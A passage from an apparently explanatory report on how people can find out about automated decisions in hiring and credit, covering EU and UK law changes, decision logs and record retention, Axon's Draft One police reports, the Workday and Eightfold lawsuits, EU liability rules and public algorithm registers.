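That date may mean little in practice, because Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. The affected person could answer that Article 86 refers to the list directly, and that legislators who wanted to delay it could easily have added it to the postponed provisions. The affected person's reading fits the wording of the omnibus better, but Article 86 is still awkward to apply before the rules that define high-risk systems.

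The larger problem is Article 111, which the omnibus also amended. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the act applies to its "operators", a term that includes deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. Taken literally, this would deny an explanation to anyone refused by an older system without such a change. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, shows that the exemption also covers new copies of the same model of system, so a vendor could keep selling an old product after 2027 without bringing it within the act. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems have not changed.

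The recital is about sparing developers new requirements and certification, and it doesn't mention people's right to an explanation, so a court might limit the exemption to those burdens. Until a court rules, Leila's safest course is to cite both laws in the same letter. The vendor behind her score may also lose the exemption if it rebuilds its product around a different language model after December 2027, though it will be debatable whether that counts as a significant change of design.

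Enforcement is uncertain too. The act sets maximum fines for breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not for breaches of Article 86, so penalties for those depend on national law. FPF reports that several member states have not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

### Amendments to the GDPR and the UK's new rules

In November 2025, the Commission published a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes it as part of the same package as the AI omnibus, but legislators moved the AI rules forward separately to finish before the August deadline. The rest of the package was not yet law when the AI omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

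The Commission's text would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could make one whenever a decision is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. That would end the common argument that a company did not need to automate a refusal. But it might make companies more willing to admit that a decision was automated, and they have to explain automated decisions.

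Another proposed change would be worse for people trying to find out what happened to them, because it would let an organisation refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. The Commission wants to stop people from using requests to harass companies or extract settlements. But an employer might also claim that a rejected applicant is abusing the right if she wants her score as evidence of discrimination. The ruling on dental records currently protects her. Parliament and the Council can still change the text.

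The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make solely automated decisions for a wider range of reasons, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. For every significant decision of this kind, organisations must give the person information about it and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

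UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When organisations judge whether the involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far they relied on profiling. This would make it harder for Leila's bank to rely on a recruiter who only glanced at the score. However, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could loosen the test without passing another act.

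British courts may take account of the SCHUFA and D&B judgments but do not have to follow them, because the Court of Justice issued both after Brexit. Under the UK act, an organisation also has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search for someone's data. A bank would find it hard to rely on that limit if it held Leila's score in its own system, but it might succeed if the only copy were in an old log at the vendor.

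## Decision logs in credit and hiring

A bank can explain an old decision properly only if someone recorded it. Organisations that use automated systems can keep a log of each decision, recording the input, the output, the system version, the time, and what a person did next. Without such a record, someone who makes an access request or uses a right to an explanation may learn very little.

### What an entry should contain

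Suppose the bank's hiring product scores Leila's CV on 27 February 2028 and the bank rejects her on 1 March. The same day, a lender refuses her a car loan because it has the wrong limit for one of her cards. These are invented log entries for the two decisions:

| Field | Job application | Car loan | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant and case | Applicant 20417, junior analyst vacancy | Applicant 5093, car loan | That the entry is about Leila |
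| Time | 27 February 2028, 21:14 | 1 March 2028, 10:02 | Which version and settings applied |
| Input as received | The CV file she uploaded | Her application form and credit file; card balance $2,700, limit $3,000 | The grounds |
| Output | Time in last job: five months. Score: 54 | Score: 150. Reasons: use of card limits, length of credit history | The grounds |
| System and model version | Product 4.2, the language model's exact version, instruction set 12 | Scorecard 7.3 | Which system |
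| Settings | Cut-off of 60 | Pass mark of 180; reasons based on applicants who only just passed | Which system, and the part it played |
| Human action | Nobody opened the file; rejection sent 1 March | None; refusal sent 1 March | The part the system played |

The existence of either entry would show that the organisation used a system at all.

For the job application, the bank needs to keep both the original CV and the details the model extracted from it. Anyone comparing them could see that Leila wrote five years and the model extracted five months. With only the extracted details, the bank could not tell whether Leila or the software had made the mistake. Running the CV through the product again might not help, because the vendor may have changed the model. Even the same language model can give one CV different scores on different runs.

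The field for human action is probably the hardest to fill in well. A button marked "reviewed" proves only that the recruiter clicked it. A better entry would record whether and when the recruiter opened the CV, and whether the score was already on the screen. These details would help settle whether the decision was solely automated under European law, or whether the score "materially influenced" it under Colorado law. But opening a file doesn't prove that the recruiter read it, and recruiters might reasonably dislike such close monitoring. Somebody could also edit an ordinary log afterwards, which is why some engineers propose tamper-evident logs.

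### What organisations must keep

No US federal rule requires employers to create a log like this. The eCFR's *§ 1602.14 Preservation of records made or kept* requires an employer to keep any hiring record it "made or kept" for one year after making it or after the hiring decision, whichever is later. If the bank's product never stored the cut-off, the bank has no record of it to preserve. And because the rule applies to employers, it may not cover records that exist only on the vendor's computers.

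Lenders have more specific duties. CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep four things for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision: the application, any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the notice and the stated reasons. Leila's score should count as information the lender used, but the rule doesn't mention the model's version.

As an exception, when software makes a decision mechanically, using only details that the lender entered from a written application, the lender may keep just those details and discard the form. Suppose Leila wrote a card limit of $10,000 and an employee typed $3,000, so that she seemed to be using 90% of her limit instead of 27%. She could still use her card statement to show that the figure was wrong, but the lender would no longer have the form that showed who made the mistake.

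Lenders must also keep for 25 months the criteria they used to choose who would receive credit offers. Those criteria could help someone whom marketing software passed over, but she would first have to learn that the offers existed.

California has the most extensive requirements for employers. Its 2025 rules extended the retention period from two years to four (Data Protection Report, *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements*, 2025), and they cover selection criteria and "automated-decision system data". *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* (Ebbink, Kahf and Khan, 2025) describes that data as including the system's inputs and outputs, and what the employer or vendor used to develop or customise it. The bank would therefore have to keep Leila's score, and probably the cut-off too,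 since it is a selection criterion.

The rules took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026). The law firm adds that vendors may count as employers' agents, so the rules might also cover some vendor records. Employers also have a reason to keep the results of any bias tests, because a court can consider evidence of testing or the lack of it.

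Colorado's act requires developers and deployers to keep records for three years. Deployers need only keep what is "reasonably necessary" to show that they complied with the act, which "may" include version identifiers. Developers must keep version identifiers and lists of changes, but their three years start when they create the record, while a deployer's start at the decision. If a vendor recorded a new version in January 2027 and a bank used it to make a decision in December 2029, the vendor could delete its record a month later. The bank would have to keep its records of the decision until December 2032, and they might refer to a version that nobody could look up.

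### The AI Act's logs and the unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems used in hiring and credit scoring, that duty now starts on 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026) describes three things the logs must cover: signs of risk or modification, data for monitoring a product after its release, and data for monitoring it in operation. Developers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. The act doesn't expressly require a hiring system to log a separate entry for each applicant, with her input, her score and the recruiter's response.

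Two technical standards are meant to supply more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. The draft European standard, EN 18229-1, covers how to implement logging, which events deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that developers would use their risk management process to identify the events worth logging. That flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to apply to many products, but a developer that sees crashes as the main risk might log every crash and very little about why the software rejected someone.

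*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither standard was final. The international one had reached its final draft, while the European one was only at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. A vendor building its logs that month would have been working from texts that could still change.

### Retention periods and deadlines

The next table applies each minimum period to the decisions about Leila, as if they had been made in each place. It assumes that she has not complained and that nobody is investigating.

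| Records | Minimum period | Earliest deletion | Leila's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | 6 months | 27 August 2028 | Depends on the claim and the country |
| US hiring records | 1 year | 1 March 2029 | 26 December 2028 for a federal discrimination charge in most states |
| Colorado records | 3 years | 1 March 2031 | 26 December 2028 for a discrimination charge |
| California hiring records | 4 years | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2031 for a complaint to the state |
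| US consumer credit records | 25 months | 1 April 2030 | 1 March 2033 for a credit discrimination lawsuit |

In most states, Leila has 300 days to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Federal rules require the bank to keep its hiring records for about two months longer than that. Once she files, the bank must keep all relevant records until the case ends, including the application forms and tests of everyone else who applied for the same job. She would need those to show that the software treated one group worse than another.

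The rule requiring lenders to keep credit records for 25 months made sense when borrowers had two years to sue, but Congress extended that limit to five years in 2010. The lender could therefore delete Leila's records 35 months before her time to sue runs out. Writing to the lender might not prevent this. The rule requires it to keep any letter in which she alleges a violation, but extends the 25-month period only if the lender is served with a lawsuit or learns of an official investigation or enforcement case. A letter that clearly threatens a lawsuit may trigger a separate general duty to preserve evidence, so stating any plan to sue explicitly could help.

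Six months is very short compared with how long a European dispute can last. CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria continued for more than five years after she first won in court. If a score is recorded only in an AI Act log, a person who waits a few months to ask about it may be unable to get the record.

However, keeping everything for years is risky, because a hiring log contains the CVs and scores of thousands of people who never worked for the company, and hackers could steal it. The GDPR also prohibits organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. An employer could reduce the risk by restricting access to old entries and deleting them once the deadlines for complaints had passed. Deleting them at six months would protect applicants' privacy but also remove evidence that some applicants need.

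### Who can read the entries

Regulators have the best access to decision logs. The CFPB expects lenders to be able to reproduce their records promptly for examiners, and Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's record-keeping requirement. Auditors see what their clients give them. A New York bias auditor, for example, needs scores for whole groups of applicants and has no reason to check whether the software misread one applicant's CV.

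People who sue can demand records from the other side, as the applicants suing Workday have done. But suing is a slow and expensive way to discover an error such as a computer reading "five years" as "five months".

US rules on keeping hiring and credit records do not give applicants a right to read those records. In Colorado, Leila can ask for the system's name and version and for her personal data, but she has no general right to see the log. Her right under European law to a copy of her data goes further, but it would not clearly cover the cut-off, which is not data about her, or the record of what the recruiter did.

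### Decisions that leave no usable entry

If a recruiter pastes Leila's CV into a general chatbot, asks whether she is worth interviewing, and then rejects her, the bank's hiring software records only that a recruiter rejected her. The chatbot's answer may remain in the recruiter's own account, where the recruiter can delete it and the bank might not be able to retrieve it. An honest search of the bank's systems would then suggest that a person made the decision alone. Many employers are already unsure whether their official tools use AI.

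A proper log can also become inaccurate when a vendor changes its model. Model developers often let customers use a general name that always points to the newest version, so a log entry that gives only that name could refer to any of several models. Colorado will require developers to tell deployers about updates likely to materially affect a system's results, but not about minor bug fixes. The company that makes the underlying language model may not have this duty if it did not market the model for these decisions, or did not know that a vendor had built it into a hiring product. The vendor would then have to detect the change on its own.

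Some entries disappear when software rescores candidates. Suppose the bank edits the job description on 10 March 2028 and the product rescores everyone, including people the bank has already rejected. Leila now gets 63. If the new score replaces the old one, an investigator will see an applicant who passed the cut-off and will probably conclude that a recruiter turned her down. The bank has arguably broken the federal rule by losing a record it made, but the evidence may be gone. Adding a new entry for each score, without replacing the old one, would avoid the problem.

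### Axon's police reports

Software that an organisation has bought and approved can still leave very few traces. Axon's Draft One, for example, uses a version of ChatGPT to turn audio from the company's police body cameras into a draft report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement and submits the report. A hiring product that wrote a paragraph about each candidate for a recruiter to edit would raise the same question of which parts the software wrote and which the person wrote.

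The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, obtained emails, policies and other records from police agencies that used Draft One. EFF's *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) reports that the software did not save its original draft, which was lost when the officer copied the text into another system and closed the browser tab. If the police report contained a false statement, nobody could check whether the software or the officer had introduced it.

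Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to keep its drafts. An Axon product manager said in a public discussion that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the drafts to the versions an officer goes through in a word processor, which nobody expects the police to keep. EFF replied that a word processor contains one person's work, while Draft One's text comes from Axon's software and then passes to the officer. EFF has the better argument, because the officer may be asked in court about a sentence that Axon's software wrote. Axon's concern about disclosure is also a reason to keep the drafts, since it suggests that defence lawyers would find them useful.

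The existing logs showed when an officer had requested a draft or signed the statement, but police forces had no simple way to list every report that involved AI. EFF notes that the news organisation Politico surveyed seven agencies in September 2024 and found that administrators could not identify the reports. Six months later, police in Lafayette, Indiana, gave EFF the same answer. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, however, required officers to include a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One", and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When a police department in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a request for its AI-written reports, an Axon representative said the company tracked them internally and exported the data.

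California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and Police1 reported that it would take effect on 1 January 2026. Under the bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, police who write a report partly or fully with AI must disclose this in the report and name the program. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI used. A defendant can therefore learn from the report that a first draft exists and ask for it.

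Axon has since changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, planned for release in December 2025, that saves original drafts. The setting is available only in the United States. It is off by default, which Axon says gives agencies time to update their policies. Administrators can also now produce a report of Draft One use across all their officers. EFF's complaint that nobody could meaningfully audit the product is out of date for agencies that turn the setting on, but it still applies to much of what happens at other agencies.

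Even with the setting on, Axon does not store the extra details that officers can type or dictate before the software writes the draft. A false statement in the saved draft could therefore have come from the officer's notes or from the model, and checking the footage might show that it was false without showing which one it came from. Agencies can also choose to delete drafts automatically when they delete the related video. Axon warns agencies that keep reports longer than video not to use this option, and a California agency that ignored the warning could break SB 524.

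The guide does show how a log can reveal an attempt to get around a restriction. By default, Draft One does not write reports about felonies or arrests. If an officer enters a felony, is blocked, and then changes the charge to something minor, both requests appear in the audit trail.

Axon has also tried to get evidence that officers read the drafts. Agencies can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which officers must delete before submitting a report. They can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. A bank could similarly test its recruiters by planting obvious errors in candidate summaries. That would catch a recruiter who approved everything unread, but one who deleted the planted errors could still miss the five months.

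## Learning through a lawsuit: Workday and Eightfold

Someone who sues in the United States can use a process called discovery to require the other side to provide documents, data and testimony. A bank that ignored Leila's email would have to answer a discovery request or explain to a judge why it shouldn't. But a judge can dismiss an implausible claim before much discovery takes place, so an applicant has to make her claim plausible using what she can see from outside.

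Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. *Mobley v. Workday* began in February 2023 in a federal court in San Francisco. It was the first proposed class action to challenge AI screening software so broadly, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Nearly four years later, the two sides are still arguing about whether Workday's AI scored most of the people who joined the case.

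### What the applicants could see

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday and was rejected for all of them. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that software could have inferred his race from his CV, which lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

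Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's original complaint in January 2024, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history from a University of Michigan project. He had not shown why discrimination law should apply to Workday, or which practice had harmed him. He filed a new complaint with more detail about his applications, and in July 2024 Lin let the main claims proceed. She cited the number of rejections and their timing, since some emails had arrived outside business hours or within an hour of his applying. Together with his allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data, this made it plausible to her that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

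Four other applicants over 40 joined him. *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit*, an account by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says that the five had together submitted more than 3,000 applications, and that some rejections came within minutes or in the middle of the night.

"Plausible" is a low standard, and most applications fail without any discrimination. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A fast rejection can also come from a fixed rule, such as one about the right to work. But the plaintiffs could describe a pattern. Leila had only one rejection, after three days, so she would probably have lost at this stage even if the software had treated her exactly as it treated them.

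### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose, so Mobley's remaining federal claims depend on disparate impact, the employment counterpart of the effects test in lending.

She also had to decide whether federal discrimination law reaches a company that supplies software to employers. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the task of rejecting people to its software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) contrasts such software with a spreadsheet, whose maker would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones.

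A vendor's liability therefore depends partly on how much its software does beyond applying the employer's own criteria. Applicants rarely know how much the software does when they sue, but Mobley could quote Workday's website, which had advertised that the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A vendor's sales material may be the best evidence available to people who can't access the product itself.

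In June 2026 Lin ruled that Californian discrimination law could apply even when both the applicant and the job were outside California, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software can screen people out because of indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies the allegations. It says that its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and that it tests them for harm to protected groups. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Lin had refused to let the company immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the age claims.

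Applicants can expect less help from the federal government than Mobley had at the start. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported him when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the guidance the commission cited has since disappeared, and that President Trump ordered the commission in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement.

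### The invitation to join

Under the federal age discrimination law, people can sue together in a "collective", which each of them has to join. In May 2025 Lin gave Mobley preliminary permission to invite applicants who were 40 or over and had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. To qualify, a person had to meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
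- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed that result to the employer, or rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday argued that nobody could qualify, because its software did not recommend or screen out anyone. But in discovery it had described an optional tool, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation. She told the two sides to negotiate over which ratings would count.

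The dispute also showed what Workday can find out about an applicant. It can see which customers have switched on AI features. It stores applicants' data, but its contracts forbid it to look at their confidential details except under a court order. If the customer agrees, it can look up a particular applicant's Candidate Skills Match result. So for at least some applicants, a record shows whether the software scored them and what the result was.

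Other companies' products made it harder to tell which system was involved. The complaint alleges that a Workday feature called Assessment Connector incorporated pymetrics, the vendor whose game-based tests Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this at the hearing. In July 2025, Lin also extended the case to applicants scored by HiredScore, whose technology Workday had acquired, and required Workday to identify the customers that used it.

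Workday objected to the scale of the invitation. It said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so hundreds of millions of people might respond. Lin replied that the definition would exclude many of them, and that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason not to tell the people affected.

### Three stages of screening

Searching Workday's records and emailing these people would have been the most direct way to reach them. Lin considered this feasible in May, but by August the plan was for the plaintiffs to pay for advertisements on social media, with none on Workday's platform.

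Picking employers from a list of Workday's customers would also have made it easier for applicants to come forward. In the *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin accepted that disclosing the general customer list might harm Workday, even if the list didn't show which customers used AI. Applicants therefore had to type in employers' names themselves.

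Two days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) required Workday to give an outside administrator a narrower list, of employers that had used its AI features, together with common misspellings of their names. If Leila were 45 and had applied to the bank through Workday, the procedure would have worked like this:

| Stage | What happens | What Leila learns |
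|---|---|---|
| 1 | She fills in an online form naming every employer she applied to through Workday since September 2020 | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The administrator compares her employers with Workday's list | Whether at least one of them is on it |
| 3 | If she joins, the lawyers ask those employers how the software rated her | Perhaps whether it recommended her |

If Leila named only the bank and passed stage 2, she would know that the bank had used Workday's AI features, but not whether it had used them on her. If she named 30 employers and passed, she would know only that at least one of them had used the features. A rejection at stage 2 would mean that no employer she named was on Workday's list, though any of them could still have used another vendor's tools. She could dispute the rejection through the plaintiffs' lawyers.

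Stage 3 also had a drawback for anyone still looking for work. The lawyers would give an applicant's name to the employers she had applied to, who would then know she had joined a discrimination case about their hiring software. The court required the notice to warn people about this.

Lin approved the final notice plan in December 2025, and KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining.

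### Workday's filings of November 2026

More than 15,000 people joined the collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up, which would leave each member to sue separately. Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' September request for a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Unlike a collective, a class action can include people who have never signed up.

Workday's main argument against the collective is that for the overwhelming majority of its members "there is no evidence" that the company's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, stresses that this is the company's position and not a finding by the court.

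Evidence is lacking partly because of the procedure. Stage 2 checked only whether the employer had used an AI feature. An employer might have turned one on after Leila applied, or used it for only some vacancies. Stage 3 was supposed to use employers' records to establish what happened to each person. Lin required the plaintiffs to prove that the software had not recommended them, and some employers may by now have lawfully deleted applications from 2020.

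Workday also points out that the applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that, by its count, had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a good argument against treating a rejection as proof that AI judged the applicant.

It is much weaker evidence that the AI made no difference. Suppose employers using a feature rejected 97% of older applicants and employers not using it rejected 92%. Rejected applicants in both groups would describe the same experience. To find an effect, someone would have to compare the scores or pass rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

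According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If this is right, it is a serious gap in an age discrimination case. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages, but the expert could use them only if the data included them.

The company also disputes how much the applicants have in common. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer sets up the features in its own way, and that recruiters and managers make the decisions. It argues that a court would therefore have to consider each job separately.

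The plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about these filings. Their September request, as BIN 1230 describes it, offers a partial answer. In it, they allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to favour people who resemble current staff. If so, the claims might share a cause even where employers chose different settings. Workday disputes this account of the training.

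Lin rejected one version of Workday's argument in May 2025, holding that differences between employers did not rule out a common policy. But she was applying a lenient test and said Workday could try again once there was more evidence. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, many of the people who joined may never learn whether its software scored them.

### Is a job score a consumer report?

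The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* are trying to get the information without having to prove discrimination. Eightfold AI sells software that rates job applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a vacancy. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California in January 2026. They argue that the rating is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would make Eightfold a consumer reporting agency like Equifax.

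The act's definition of a consumer report covers more than credit. It includes information about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that an agency supplies for use in hiring. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply such reports to others.

If Leila's score of 54 were a consumer report, she would have these rights under the act:

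| When | What Leila would get |
|---|---|
| Before the bank obtains the report | A separate written disclosure, and the right to refuse permission |
| Before the bank rejects her because of it | A copy of the report and a summary of her rights |
| After the rejection | The vendor's name and contact details |
| When she asks the vendor | The information in her file and its sources, though the vendor could withhold scores and predictions |
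| When she disputes an error | A free investigation, normally within 30 days |

The copy before rejection would be especially valuable because, if it showed that the software had recorded her last job as lasting five months, Leila could object while the position was still open. If the vendor's report contained only the number 54, she would still know that a score existed and could ask the vendor for the data in her file. She could also sue without showing that the score was biased. A company that wilfully breaks the act can owe each person between $100 and $1,000 even without proof of financial loss, although a federal court would require her to show some concrete harm.

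Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that this software analyses information the applicants have provided. On this view, Eightfold is a software supplier and not a reporting agency.

An earlier case about mortgages supports that defence. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter software had wrongly reported that a couple had been through a foreclosure, when they had sold their home for less than they owed on it. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Fannie Mae was not a reporting agency. The court reasoned that the lender had assembled and evaluated the couple's information, and that Fannie Mae had only supplied the tool.

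The plaintiffs can try to argue that the facts of their case are different. They allege that Eightfold adds information from other sources, including social media profiles, to what applicants submit. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data from candidates and its customers. A company that collects its own information about people and sells ratings based on it would look much more like Equifax than like a spreadsheet maker. But a dismissal at this stage could end the case before discovery showed whose account was right.

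This distinction could also leave Leila without rights under the act, even if Kistler and Bhaumik won, because her vendor scored only the CV and job description that the bank's system passed on. She couldn't work this out herself because she doesn't know what data the vendor used, which is one of the things the act would let her find out.

In a 2024 circular on hiring, since withdrawn, the CFPB said that algorithmic scores about workers could be consumer reports, which is closer to the applicants' view. Courts never had to follow the circular, and they can still reach the same conclusion.

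### Cost, confidentiality and arbitration

There have been few lawsuits over hiring software. Experts cited by Claims Journal suggest that many applicants don't know when employers use it, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

Suing is also expensive. The Workday plaintiffs had to pay for the advertisements and share the administrator's fees, although Lin made Workday pay for matching the employers' names by hand because the company had wanted to keep its customer list private. By November 2026 the court's record of the case had reached 450 numbered entries. Lawyers who are paid only if they win usually want claims they can bring for many people at once, so they are unlikely to be interested in a misread date on one CV, however clear the mistake.

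Even a successful discovery request may not inform anyone outside the case. Judges often issue protective orders, which restrict who can see the material and what they can do with it. In the Workday case, the order covers the applicants' eligibility forms, and Lin initially left open whether even the plaintiffs' lawyers would receive the list of employers. Such limits are reasonable because the records contain applicants' personal data and companies' secrets, but the next person one of those employers rejects may have to seek the same information all over again.

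Some employers ask applicants to accept an arbitration clause when they apply, which can keep a dispute out of court. A private arbitrator then decides the case, usually with less discovery and no public record. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that employers can enforce clauses that require workers to bring their claims individually. That would be a particular problem for a case like Mobley's, which relies on evidence from many applications. But a vendor that did not sign the agreement may be unable to enforce it, which is another reason for an applicant to find out who the vendor is.

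### Disclosure under EU liability law

Most European courts allow less discovery than American courts do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, gives some claimants more help. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after that date.

A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

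The directive can also help someone identify whom to sue. If she can't find a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that names neither within a month can itself be liable.

But these rules cover only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. If a defective AI agent destroyed Leila's family photos, she might be able to bring a claim. A lost job or a refused loan does not count, and according to the directive's recitals, discrimination and privacy breaches alone should not trigger liability.

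The AI Liability Directive, a separate law that the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have come much closer to helping her. It would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, to disclose evidence. If a company had refused to provide evidence, a person could have asked for an order before suing, provided she could show a plausible claim for damages. The proposal did not limit the types of harm, so it could have covered discrimination wherever national law allowed compensation for it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

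Discrimination law can still give a rejected applicant in the EU some help. In *Meister v Speech Design* (2012), a company had twice turned down a Russian-born engineer without an interview and would not tell her anything about the person it hired. The Court of Justice ruled that EU discrimination law gave her no right to that information, but that a court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. If Leila had other evidence that the bank's office in Vienna had discriminated against her, its silence about how it chose could strengthen her case.

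## Registers and disclosure by public bodies

The applicants suing Workday are still trying to find out which employers used its AI on them. Some governments publish registers of the automated tools their own agencies use.

For each tool, the agency fills in a standard form about the tool's purpose, its supplier, the data it uses and what staff do with the result. Someone who has received a decision from that agency can then look for a tool whose purpose matches the decision and ask about it by name.

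People can learn the most about their own case from a register entry when the agency uses the tool on everybody. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the health inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it prioritise new healthcare providers. Every new provider fills in a form that goes into this system, so a provider that reads the entry knows the tool has processed its form.

### Four registers compared

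| Register | Size | Who lists tools | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 86 tools from 19 agencies in 2025 | City agencies, once a year | Each agency decides which of its tools qualify |
| UK | 136 records from 73 public bodies by August 2026 | Central government departments and many national public bodies | Councils and police forces don't have to take part |
| Netherlands | 1,450 descriptions by June 2026 | Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies that join | Many municipalities have published nothing |
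| EU | Not yet open | Developers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Private deployers are exempt, and police entries are secret |

The UK's algorithmic transparency records cover tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Public bodies had published six records by spring 2024. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the number rose to 59 by May 2025, after the government made the records mandatory for central departments. Tesseract Academy has compiled the records and counts 136.

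*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the government had published a record for every relevant tool it had identified in its departments by March of that year. This does not cover any tools officials missed, or tools used by the departments' associated public bodies.

Outsiders had already found far more tools than the early official list contained. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register, which had 55 tools in August 2024. The charity rated 38 of them low for transparency and only one high, according to Stuart's *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, a post on a forum for benefits advisers.

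A public body might refuse to release information because it plans to publish it later. Someone made a freedom of information request to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, for its list of AI tools due to go on the register. The department refused for this reason in February 2025, according to a document from the ICO, which also handles information complaints.

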